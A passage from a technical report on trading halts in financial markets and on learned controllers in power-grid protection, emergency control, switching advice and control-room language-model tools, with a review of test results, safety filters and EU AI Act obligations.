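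In the model, halts make investors worse off overall when people trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off when people trade mainly on mistaken beliefs. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) study a different danger, that investors may sell only because they expect others to sell, as depositors do in a bank run. A halt can interrupt this selling, but they also find conditions in which halts do harm.

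China provides a striking case for the magnet effect. Its scheme, introduced in January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 percent and closed it for the day at 7 percent. The market reached both triggers on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities withdrew the scheme after four trading days. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

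The design made matters worse because only two percentage points separated the halt from closure, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell at once. The American triggers of 1997 had the same fault, and market officials later thought it might have added to the selling that afternoon. The current American triggers are six percentage points apart, and the second one stops trading for only 15 minutes.

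In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China when it recommended raising the first American trigger for a trading halt from 7 to 10 percent. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group disagreed after March 2020, and the one person who had served on both bodies changed position. The index had fallen 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and on 16 March it fell as much as 12.18 percent before recovering, short of the second trigger at 13 percent.

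This evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues found support for their model in market data, while the Working Group relied mainly on where prices stopped on a handful of days. On three of the four days with halts, the index reached the trigger less than six minutes after the opening, so there was almost no trading before the halt to study. Volatility also rises in any steep fall, whether or not a trigger is nearby. A better test would compare similar falls under different triggers, but the S&P 500 fell 7 percent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. On 4 April 2025 it closed 6 percent down, another day when it didn't reach the trigger for a halt.

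Some evidence also suggests that the possibility of a halt discourages buyers. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, told NYSE they had held back on 24 August 2015 partly because they feared a market-wide halt, which could have left them holding shares they couldn't sell. Holding back like this would weaken a falling market even if nobody sold early.

In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen questioned whether the market needed so many pauses in March 2020, during "a major fundamental shock". A 15-minute halt may be long enough to find the cause of a sudden mistake, such as a faulty program, but nobody could work out the cost of a pandemic in that time.

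### Overnight trading and markets that never close

Other countries set their triggers and pauses differently. On 5 August 2024, South Korea stopped share trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8 percent, and the index closed down 8.8 percent. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4 percent the same day. Japan limits how far each share can move in a day and briefly pauses futures trading, but it has no market-wide halt for shares.

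In the United States, the market-wide halt covers only the regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver objects that no coordinated rules apply before the opening. When futures reached their overnight limit in March 2020, traders could see that the price was stuck but not how much further it would have fallen. CME widened the overnight limit from 5 to 7 percent that October and added limits at 3.5 percent that move with the price. It also let futures reopen five minutes before shares during a daytime halt, to give traders an early indication of prices. Optiver wants the overnight limit to work like the daytime halt, with a pause followed by a reopening.

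The gap matters more as trading hours grow. In November 2024 the SEC approved an exchange, 24X, that planned to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays, and the large exchanges have also pursued longer hours. If prices fell at 3 a.m., fewer people would be at work to use a pause, even if the rules provided one.

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, and their exchanges have no shared trading halt. Many exchanges let customers borrow heavily, and when a customer's collateral runs short, a computer closes the position by selling into the falling market. On 10 and 11 October 2025, exchanges closed about $19 billion of such positions within 24 hours. Customers could have prevented some of those sales by adding collateral, but only if they were awake and added it before the computer sold.

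## How well do learned controllers perform in grid protection and emergency control?

Most protective relays follow fixed rules. In Ohio in 2003, southern California in 2011 and Britain in 2019, protection tripped at settings that engineers had chosen well in advance and that did not suit the conditions on the day. Engineers use machine learning to fit a learned controller's response to data or simulations, instead of writing explicit rules. In principle, such a controller can respond differently when, for example, the grid is heavily loaded or short of inertia.

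Utilities already use machine learning for slow jobs such as forecasting demand and weather, as Utility Dive (2026) reports. The evidence gets thinner as the time available gets shorter:

| Job | Time available | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying faults in relays | Milliseconds | Research, mostly on simulated faults |
| Emergency load shedding and generator braking | Seconds | Simulated only |
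| Advice on switching and dispatch | Minutes to a day | An optimisation tool in service; learned controllers in competitions and early trials |

The first two entries describe published work. Manufacturers and utilities may be running trials that they have not reported.

### Detecting faults in milliseconds

A learned fault detector takes a short stretch, or window, of voltage and current readings and calculates the probability of a fault. It signals a trip when that probability exceeds a threshold. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested three such detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line with two parallel circuits. All three scored above 0.999 on a common measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random fault window above a random healthy one. The researchers then set each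 threshold to allow false alarms in about one healthy window in 1,000, which exposed large differences:

| Detector | Ranking score | Windows missed during an established fault | Simulated faults with a false alarm after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 16.8% |

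The detectors make a decision every 2.5 milliseconds, or several hundred per simulated fault, so a tiny error rate per decision adds up. Even the best one raised a false alarm after about one fault in nine, once the line was healthy again. A threshold set to allow 100 times fewer false alarms cut this to one fault in 500, but the detector then missed 1.6 percent of fault windows. A missed window is less serious than a missed fault, because the detector decides again 2.5 milliseconds later. At the original threshold, the decision trees and the neural network both caught every fault within 40 milliseconds.

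Half the detections came within 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds of the start of the fault, not counting the time to filter the measurements, send them, run the program and open the breaker. In Arizona in 2011, conventional relays and breakers took 43 milliseconds in total to disconnect a faulted line, so faster detection could remove only part of the delay. The study also does not show that learned detectors beat modern relays, because its conventional comparison was a deliberately simple detector that responds to imbalance between the three phases and can barely detect faults that affect all three equally.

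Fault detectors can also fail when moved to a different relay. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026, *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*) trained a small neural network on the readings of one relay in a simulated 110 kV grid and then tested it at the seven others. On average, false alarms rose from 8.8 to 34.1 percent of healthy windows, and in the worst pairing they reached about 91 percent. Missed fault windows fell from 39.9 to 31.8 percent, so a standard score that combines the two kinds of error hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem on its own. The network had to detect faults anywhere on the grid from local readings, which is harder than a relay's usual job, and better designs might transfer better.

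Lost measurements affect some tasks much more than others. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025), a model could still identify the type of fault without measurements of current, but its average error in locating the fault rose from 7.8 to 20.6 percent of the line's length. That is slightly larger than the 20 percent margin that a distance relay's first zone typically leaves.

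### Too few real faults

A relay may go years without encountering a fault, so there is little real data to learn from. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues report in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) that, of the 119 studies in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), only 16 percent used real-world data and fewer than 2 percent published their code or models. More than half did not state the sampling frequency, which is needed to repeat the work.

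France's grid operator, RTE, has published 12,053 recordings from its 90 kV network, without labels marking which contain faults or when those faults began. In *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule-based program to find the faults and checked 300 recordings by hand. The program found 96.6 percent of the faults in that sample, but about one detection in five was wrong, mainly because switching operations can look like faults. The 9,022 simulated faults used to test the three learned detectors included no separate switching events, so the results above do not measure how often such events would cause a false trip.

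Most of these protection studies come from one research group in Erlangen, Germany. The group has been unusually frank about its field's weaknesses, but other groups need to repeat the tests on other grids.

### An emergency controller, step by step

After a short circuit, home air conditioner motors can stall. Stalled motors draw so much current that the voltage stays low for several seconds after relays have cleared the fault. Conventional undervoltage relays respond by disconnecting customers in steps, but each relay measures voltage only at its own substation and may disconnect more customers than necessary.

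Huang, Huang and colleagues began the modern work on learned emergency control with *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They cited the 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout as a case in which operators had too little time. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually favours the actions that bring the highest rewards. The researchers trained such a program to shed load at three substations in a standard test model with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

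Every 0.1 seconds the controller receives 11 measurements, which are the voltages at and near four buses and the share of customers still connected at each of the three substations. Its input is the latest set and nine earlier ones, 110 numbers in total, because a single reading cannot show whether the voltage is rising or falling.

**Actions.** At each substation it can disconnect 20 percent of the original load or do nothing, which makes 2³ = 8 possible combinations.

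**Reward.** The researchers wanted voltage to recover to 0.8 of its normal value within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. At each step the controller receives

reward = −260 · (total voltage shortfall) − 150 · (load shed) − 3 · (invalid actions)

An invalid action is an attempt to disconnect load where none is left. If any voltage is still below 0.95 four seconds after the fault clears, the reward is −1,000 instead.

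Suppose the voltage at one bus is 0.85 one second after the fault, which is 0.05 too low. With a weight of 260, the penalty is 13 points for every 0.1-second step. In one test, 20 percent of the load at one substation was 40 MW, or 0.4 on the usual scale where 1 means 100 MW. With a weight of 150, disconnecting it would bring a single penalty of 60 points. Shedding improves the score if it removes the shortfall for at least five steps, or half a second. The people who chose the weights therefore decided how many customers should lose power to speed up the recovery, and training only finds out how to apply that decision.

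**Training.** The simulator creates a short circuit at one of three buses, lasting 0.05 or 0.08 seconds, or no fault at all. The controller begins by choosing actions at random. A neural network learns to estimate Q, the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, by adjusting its estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is any action available there, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Training took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours on one workstation.

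During execution, the trained network no longer changes. At each step it calculates an estimate for each of the eight combinations of actions, and the controller takes the combination with the highest estimate. The controller can make only about three decisions before the first voltage target is due.

The researchers then simulated 960 new cases with different loads, fault locations and fault durations. In 462 of them the grid needed load shedding, and the learned controller earned a higher reward than undervoltage relays in 92 percent of these. They also compared it with predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to search for the best actions. The learned controller did better in 57 percent of the cases when that model was accurate and in 91 percent when two of the model's settings for air-conditioner behaviour were 10 percent off.

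These results are good, with some reservations. The researchers judged the controller by the same reward they had trained it to maximise, and compared it with relays that were not designed for that reward. In the one case they described in detail, though, the controller also did better by ordinary standards, disconnecting about 135 MW less than the relays and restoring the voltage sooner. A 10 percent error in one component is a mild test of how well the controller copes with a wrong model. Adding 1 percent random noise to the readings did not change its decisions, but random noise is much easier to withstand than false data that an attacker has chosen to push the network into a particular action.

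The learned controller's reported computing time averaged 0.13 seconds, against 23.73 for predictive control. If that covers a whole simulated event of eight seconds, each decision takes the learned controller less than 2 milliseconds. If it covers one decision, the learned controller is too slow for its 0.1-second schedule. Predictive control is too slow for that schedule in either case.

Huang and colleagues also trained a controller for a 400 MW braking resistor, which absorbs power so that generators do not speed up and fall out of step during a fault. Without it, their small test grid lost stability if a certain short circuit lasted more than 0.583 seconds. With it, the grid remained stable in all 220 test cases, some with faults lasting up to 0.7 seconds. They acknowledged that their simulations differ from real grids. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (Huang,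 Chen and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, used a 300-bus model and a controller that adapts quickly to new conditions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer controllers are designed for different emergencies but are often tested on the same small grids. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) gives each generator in the 39-bus model its own learned controller, which also receives frequency readings from the two generators with the strongest electrical connection to it. The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, including trials with three faults that were not used in training. On average they stabilised it 72 percent sooner than a centralised baseline, using a seventh to a fourteenth of the control power.

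Twenty-four successes are not many for an emergency system. If the trials were independent and equally likely to fail, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the controllers fail less than about 12 percent of the time. Trials with unseen faults are better evidence of reliability than repeats of familiar ones, and there were only three unseen faults.

A simple fixed rule can also perform nearly as well as a learned controller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025), a learned controller that adjusted generators to stop a cascade succeeded in 97.8 percent of runs on a 118-bus grid. Running every generator at half its maximum output succeeded in 97.0 percent. With 1,000 runs for each method, chance could easily produce that gap. On a 14-bus grid, the learned controller succeeded in 95.5 percent of runs, and the best fixed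 rule, running every generator at maximum output, succeeded in 93.3 percent. The fixed rules depended heavily on the grid, since the same rule succeeded in only 8.4 percent of runs on the 118-bus grid. The learned controller's advantage was that it did well on both grids, after training separately on each.

A controller that reacts only to present measurements may act too late. According to *Quantum-Embedded Dynamic Security Control using Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), generators that are losing synchronism can get beyond recovery while the controller waits several steps for the problem to become clear. The paper therefore proposes a controller that acts on predicted values.

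Demand may also differ from anything in the controller's training. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests this by keeping a trained controller fixed while making demand more uncertain. It also uses a statistical filter to correct noisy readings of demand. In a first experiment with a simple rule-based controller, the filter substantially extended the time the grid survived without any change to the rule.

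### Advice on switching, in minutes

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes power. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. European operators already consider such switching in day-ahead planning, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). The number of options makes it hard to choose an action. Even a 14-bus grid offers 405 single switching actions, and a real grid has thousands of buses.

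In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, entrants wrote programs to keep a simulated grid running as long as possible. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes how the entries developed and compares several methods on the 14-bus grid from the first competition. Each scenario lasted 28 days, divided into 8,064 five-minute steps.

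| Method | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.5% |
| Learning to change generator output | 20.7% |
| Learning to switch connections | 40.3% |
| The same kind of learning, with better training and added rules | 91.8% |
| Searching ahead, based on the 2022 winner | 92.8% |
| Searching ahead, with a simpler reward | 98.4% |

The last two methods adapt AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The controller stays idle until a line reaches 98 percent of its limit, then simulates up to 250 possibilities before acting. A reward based only on whether the grid survived worked better than more elaborate ones, and giving the controller only line loads worked slightly better than giving it all the available data.

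An average of 98.4 percent could mean that the grid collapsed about 10 hours before the end of the month in every scenario, or that it collapsed earlier in a few scenarios and not at all in the others. The figure also overstates typical performance because it averages the best result from each of four training runs. A real operator could not accept that rate of collapse, though the program had no people to help it in the simulation.

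Successful competition entries rarely relied on learning alone. Most combined it with engineers' rules, checked each action in a simulator first, and intervened only when the grid was in danger, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). Programs without any reinforcement learning also took several top-three places.

The best-known tool in actual service is GridOptions, at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author who works for TenneT, describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. The tool suggests switching actions for the same day or the next and shows the evidence for and against each, so the operator compares options instead of accepting or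 rejecting one recommendation. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes it as an optimisation method, which searches for good answers each time instead of applying a response learned from data.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how learned tools could give operators faster information and recommendations. NESO surveyed software for choosing switching actions and found a handful of operators in early, promising stages of using machine learning, but no product that yet handled overheating, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

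### Safeguards, and what each one proves

Training can discourage dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) built safety constraints into the learning process. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) used a penalty that grows without limit as the grid approaches a safety boundary. Both methods make violations rarer in simulation, but a training penalty doesn't block unsafe actions in situations the controller has never encountered.

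A stronger approach restricts the controller so that every possible version of it is stable. For example, engineers can design a neural network that sets a battery's output according to frequency, so that the output is zero at 50 Hz, always opposes the deviation and grows with it. This is droop control with a learned curve in place of a straight line. They can then prove that frequency will settle whatever curve the training produces, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025), which compares reinforcement learning with a Lyapunov-based design, cites several learned controllers with stability guarantees.

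Such a proof applies to a simplified model of the grid, usually one where equipment responds instantly and never reaches its limits. It also shows only that frequency eventually settles. Before then, frequency could still fall below 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts in England and Wales.

A safety filter deals with limits of that kind. It checks each action the learned controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the system safe. In one common design, engineers define a barrier function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter solves

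minimise (u − u_learned)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here u is the action taken, and α controls how fast the system may approach the edge. With h = f − 48.8 and α = 0.5 per second, a frequency of 49.3 Hz gives h = 0.5, so frequency may fall by at most 0.25 Hz per second. By the swing equation, a grid with 100 GW·s of stored energy stays within that limit if its power shortage is at most 1,000 MW. If the grid is 1,500 MW short and the learned controller commands 300 MW from the battery, the filter raises the command to 500 MW.

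The filter guarantees that frequency stays above the limit if the model is right and the battery is big enough and responds immediately. If the grid actually has 50 GW·s of inertia, a shortage of 1,000 MW makes frequency fall at 0.5 Hz per second, and a battery with a delay may respond too late. The filter also can't correct measurement errors, so a frequency meter that reads 0.1 Hz too high, because of a defect or an attack, lowers the real limit to 48.7 Hz.

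Runtime assurance requires less of the learned controller because it does not adjust individual actions. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system while a simple monitor checks whether a verified backup could still recover from the present state. If recovery is about to become impossible, the monitor switches control to the backup. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup. The proof holds whatever the complex controller does, provided that the system starts in a recoverable state, the measurements are correct and no disturbance is larger than the designers assumed.

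The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for it to work. Suppose the backup can cover the whole shortage but needs 0.3 seconds to take effect, including the wait for the next check. If frequency falls at 0.135 Hz per second, roughly the early rate in Britain in 2019, the monitor can wait until 48.84 Hz, which gives the learned controller more than eight seconds. At 3.5 Hz per second, the rate in the Czech island in 2025, it must switch at 49.85 Hz, about 0.04 seconds after the fall begins. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds might not act at all before then. If another power station could fail during those 0.3 seconds, the monitor has to switch even earlier.

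Huang and colleagues' 2019 controller had no such monitor. They penalized violations of safety limits in the reward and listed safety guarantees as future work.

### What engineering bodies and regulators require

Manufacturers test conventional relays against standards such as IEC 60255 before utilities rely on them. Oelhaf and colleagues point out that learned relays have no established equivalent. Their paper on a standard framework proposes common rules for reporting tests but no certification procedure.

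Existing relay rules illustrate one reason learned relays are hard to certify. Under PRC-023, an engineer checks a distance relay at one voltage and one angle. The relay's reach follows a known geometric shape, so that check also determines how it behaves at nearby values. A learned relay could pass the same check and still respond wrongly at a slightly lower voltage or a slightly larger angle.

Engineering bodies have so far published more guidance than requirements on AI. The IEEE's protection committee, PSRC, issued a working-group report, *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System* (2023). NERC has published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. CIGRÉ, an international association of grid engineers, warned that less human oversight can leave staff with a poorer understanding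 of how AI affects operations. In a March 2026 presentation, Texas RE (2026) described AI as applied statistics that supports human decisions, which fits a forecasting tool much better than a relay. New York regulators audited their utilities' use of AI and warned in September 2026 of a "growing dependency" that creates new risks for critical infrastructure, Utility Dive reported.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Suppliers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved a delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, did the same on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's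 *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026).

The new deadline for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper. For AI that serves as a safety component of products under separate EU safety laws, it is 2 August 2028. National authorities will enforce the critical infrastructure rules, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*.

The same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A learned relay that can disconnect a line would probably still qualify, while a program that only forecasts demand probably would not. A program that advises operators on switching is harder to classify, because a bad recommendation can overload a line but an operator has to accept it first. Nobody can approve a decision that takes two milliseconds, so human oversight of a learned relay could only mean that people test it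 beforehand, review its trips afterwards and can switch it off.

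## Do learned controllers blur the boundary between fast and slow layers?

Published tests of the fastest learned controllers are all simulations, so nobody has yet measured how such controllers would affect the slower layers of a working grid. They could blur the boundary in two ways. Automatic loops could overlap in speed, so that engineers can no longer design them one at a time, or software could take over the slow decisions from people. A utility could merge two automatic loops without taking any decision away from its dispatchers, or let software do the dispatching while keeping every loop ten times slower than the one inside it.

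### Merging layers without learning

Engineers merged control layers without any machine learning. Dörfler, Simpson-Porco and Bullo (2014), in *Breaking the Hierarchy*, did it for microgrids, which are small local networks that can run cut off from the main grid. Each inverter in their design follows ordinary droop control and adds some extra power s, which changes according to

k_i · ds_i/dt = −D_i · Δf_i + Σ_j w_ij · (s_j / D_j − s_i / D_i)

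Here Δf is the frequency deviation, D is the inverter's droop strength in kilowatts per hertz, k sets how slowly the extra power s changes, and w is the weight that inverter i gives to messages from its neighbour j. The first term keeps raising the power while frequency is below normal. The sum pulls the s/D ratios of neighbouring inverters together. Without the sum, the inverters could restore the frequency but would share the load arbitrarily.

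Suppose demand rises by 30 kW in a microgrid with two inverters, whose droop strengths are 200 and 100 kW per hertz. Under droop control alone, the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz and the inverters supply 20 and 10 kW. The extra term in the controller then brings the frequency back to normal without changing those shares. If the second inverter's costs rise twice as steeply as the first's, this is also the cheapest split, about 11 percent cheaper than 15 kW each. One controller therefore performs primary, secondary and tertiary control, using only messages between neighbours and no central computer.

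Dörfler and colleagues proved that the merged controller is stable exactly when droop control alone would be stable, which holds as long as no line has to carry more power than its voltage and impedance allow. The constant k can be any positive number, so a limit on line flows replaces the limit on speed.

The proof covers small disturbances in networks without loops, and it treats messages as instantaneous. It assumes that the fast control loops inside each inverter have already settled, so one time-scale separation remains at the lowest layer. People still choose the cost figures and make decisions the cost formula doesn't cover, such as calling in a repair crew before a storm.

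### How fast can an optimiser run?

Feedback optimisation merges layers differently. Usually a computer calculates the cheapest settings from a model of the grid and sends them to the controllers. In feedback optimisation, the computer measures the grid, moves the settings a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and measures again:

du/dt = −ε · Hᵀ · ∇Φ(x, u)

Here u is the settings, x is the measured state of the grid, and Φ is the cost. H describes how much each setting changes the settled state, and ε sets the speed. The computer needs no model other than H. *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on a real distribution grid. The method kept the voltage within limits without measuring customers' demand, whereas calculating the settings in advance required an accurate model and a measurement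 of every load.

The method has a speed limit, because a measurement is misleading if the grid is still reacting to the last change. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, proved that the combined system is stable if

ε < γ / (ζ · L)

where γ measures how quickly the grid settles, ζ how far a change of settings throws it off, and L how strongly the optimiser reacts to a measurement that has not settled. The bound is cautious. In two simulated examples, instability set in only at about 10 and 290 times the bound, although the second system converged much more slowly well before that. For an optimiser steering a plant with two 1-second lags, which follows the same equation as the tank-level example, a standard calculation of the bound gives 0.4, while the true limit is 2.

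*A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation* (Bianchi and Dörfler, 2024) shows that some systems need no limit on the optimiser's speed. The condition compares how strongly the grid and the optimiser each settle when left alone with how strongly each disturbs the other. If the product of the two settling rates is larger than the product of the two disturbances, the system is stable at any ε. Engineers can force this condition to hold by adding a penalty for large settings, but the optimiser then no longer reaches the true optimum.

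Suppose the optimiser for the two-lag plant minimises (x − r)²/2, where r is the target. With an added penalty of ρu²/2 and ρ just above 1/8, the loop is stable at every speed, but it settles about 11 percent short of the target. Bianchi and Dörfler's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this example it would require an even larger penalty.

Engineers have kept the gap between fast and slow layers in working grids. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that has run around the clock in northern Switzerland since December 2022. It receives measurements once a minute and chooses among nine power factors for 16 inverters, to earn payments for reactive power while keeping the voltage within limits. It runs far more slowly than the inverters below it. The Swiss transmission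 operator above it recalculates voltage targets every 15 minutes, 15 times less often. In the 84 seconds of the Iberian collapse, the controller would have received one or two measurements.

Feedback proved useful in Switzerland because, at low output, the inverters acted like capacitors when the controller had commanded them to act like inductors. A calculation made in advance would have missed this. According to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026), the published field and simulation work on feedback optimisation concerns slow grid operation and leaves out the dynamics of primary and secondary frequency control.

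### Do learned controllers come with such a condition?

Some do, when designed to. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) uses the same idea for secondary control as the battery controllers with a learned droop curve. Every curve that training can produce also returns the frequency to normal at the lowest cost. Training chooses the curve to speed up recovery and to limit both the deepest frequency dip and the control effort. The guarantee on recovery speed is weaker because it assumes ideal conditions and an infinitely long training horizon. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) also makes stability a constraint on training.

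Most learned emergency controllers lack a condition of this kind. The load-shedding controller that Huang and colleagues trained in 2019 had passed hundreds of simulated tests, but only with equipment running at the simulator's speeds. If a utility later installs batteries that respond three times faster, an engineer using a rule of thumb can recalculate the gap between the loops in a minute, whereas one using an unrestricted neural network has to rerun the tests and hope that they cover the new interaction.

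Fast and slow layers can therefore overlap without learning. Dörfler and colleagues merged them with two lines of algebra and could state the exact conditions under which the result was safe. An unrestricted learned controller can merge the layers without anyone being able to state those conditions.

### Protection settings that change with conditions

The least visible of the three ways people can lose control of slow decisions is through software that retunes protection. Digital relays can store several groups of settings and switch between them on command. An adaptive scheme uses this to match the settings to current weather, power flows or system inertia.

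The 345 kV line's four-hour rating of 1,000 A limited the relay's reach at the test angle to 113 ohms under the 150 percent rule. On a cold, windy afternoon the line can safely carry more. If software raises the rating to 1,400 A, the limit falls to about 81 ohms. The relay in the earlier example reaches 86 ohms at that angle, so the software has to shorten its maximum reach from 150 to about 140 ohms. The relay still covers the far end of the next line, at 120 ohms.

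An engineer could approve this arrangement in advance by fixing a permitted range, say from 125 to 150 ohms, and a default setting for when communication fails. The engineer still makes the slow decision, but now chooses a range. If the software may choose any value it calculates, nobody has approved the setting used to disconnect the line.

How often the software updates the settings matters too. Weather changes over hours, so an update every 15 minutes is enough to follow it. During the 2011 Pacific Southwest cascade, an adaptive scheme could have helped only by acting in seconds, which would have made it part of the fast layer, with no person involved.

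Frequent updates also change the kind of error to expect. A scheme that updates every 15 minutes chooses a setting for each relay about 35,000 times a year. A wrong setting normally lasts only 15 minutes, whereas the mistaken transformer setting of 2011 was still uncorrected when the cascade began. But a fault in the software or its data can give many relays wrong settings at the same time, and N-1 security does not cover errors in a whole region's protection.

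### Approving advice against a deadline

Software can also speed up a decision while leaving it with the operator. After a loss of 3,000 MW in continental Europe, operators may have 2.5 minutes to order manual reserve. If a tool identifies the lost plants and recommends an order within 30 seconds, the operator has two minutes left to check the recommendation. This helps because diagnosis takes most of an operator's time in an emergency.

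By the formula for nuclear crews' response times, with the same spread between people as before, about 8 percent of operators will not finish a check in time if it typically takes one minute, and half will not if it typically takes two. Those who run out of time must either approve an order they have not checked or let the deadline pass, and most would probably approve it.

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others tested how people use computer aids that are usually right in simulated flight tasks. Participants with an aid missed events it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants without an aid did better on the monitoring task. Those aids were far simpler than today's tools and the tasks were not grid operation, so the results support only a general suspicion that people rely too much on such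 aids.

Evidence about grid operators themselves is thin. PNNL, an American national laboratory, interrupted operators from four utilities with questions during simulator training to measure how well they understood what was happening. The tests did not involve advice from a machine, but the same method could show whether operators check such advice when they are short of time. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that operators will catch a tool's mistakes in an emergency is an assumption, like Boeing's four-second pilot response.

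### Language models in control rooms

The most substantial deployment is at CAISO, California's grid operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. CAISO receives more than 700 requests a day to take power stations and lines out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a system of language-model agents (programs in which a language model calls other software to carry out a task) that CAISO now uses daily to review these requests. Each night the system analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anomalies. Human reviewers make the decisions. Khuhro is a senior vice president of the company that built the system with CAISO.

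This work is slow by nature, since planning for an outage can begin 120 days ahead. The reviewers' workload is what limits it. Before the system was introduced, staff spent about 40 hours reviewing a day's 700 requests, or a little over three minutes each. The agents need about a second for each request. The system saves staff time only if reviewers look less closely at the requests it does not flag. That may be worthwhile, because a person with three minutes also misses things. But the reported results cover speed and do not include a count of the problems that the agents missed.

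Most other work is at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a testbed at the French grid operator RTE, where agents set up and run grid simulations under human supervision. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents an alarm-analysis tool from an American national laboratory that runs on the utility's own computers to assist the operator. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is paying for more tools that support operators in real time.

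Language models can give different answers to the same question, a problem that relays don't have. One expert told RTO Insider that this randomness is a deliberate feature. At the panel that Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson added that the models make up types of data and sometimes don't follow instructions. He proposed having them call conventional power-flow software and rerun the security calculation on any action they recommend. That check is useful, but it relies on the same measurements and grid model as the recommendation. In the Czech Republic in 2025, the security calculation was wrong because it assumed that generators would stay connected, and an agent that used it would have been wrong too.

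Households may matter as well. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) reaches that conclusion about language-model agents. If many homes let similar agents decide when to charge cars and run heat pumps, thousands of separate human choices could become one fast, simultaneous response, much as the data centres in Virginia left the grid together.

### Retraining as a new slow loop

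A controller that does not change while it runs is easy to assign to a fast or slow layer. But its owner will want to retrain it as the grid changes, and retraining is itself a control loop, because the utility records the results of the controller's actions and uses those records to change how it acts next. Training Huang and colleagues' controller took 21 hours, so an owner with one workstation could produce a new version every day.

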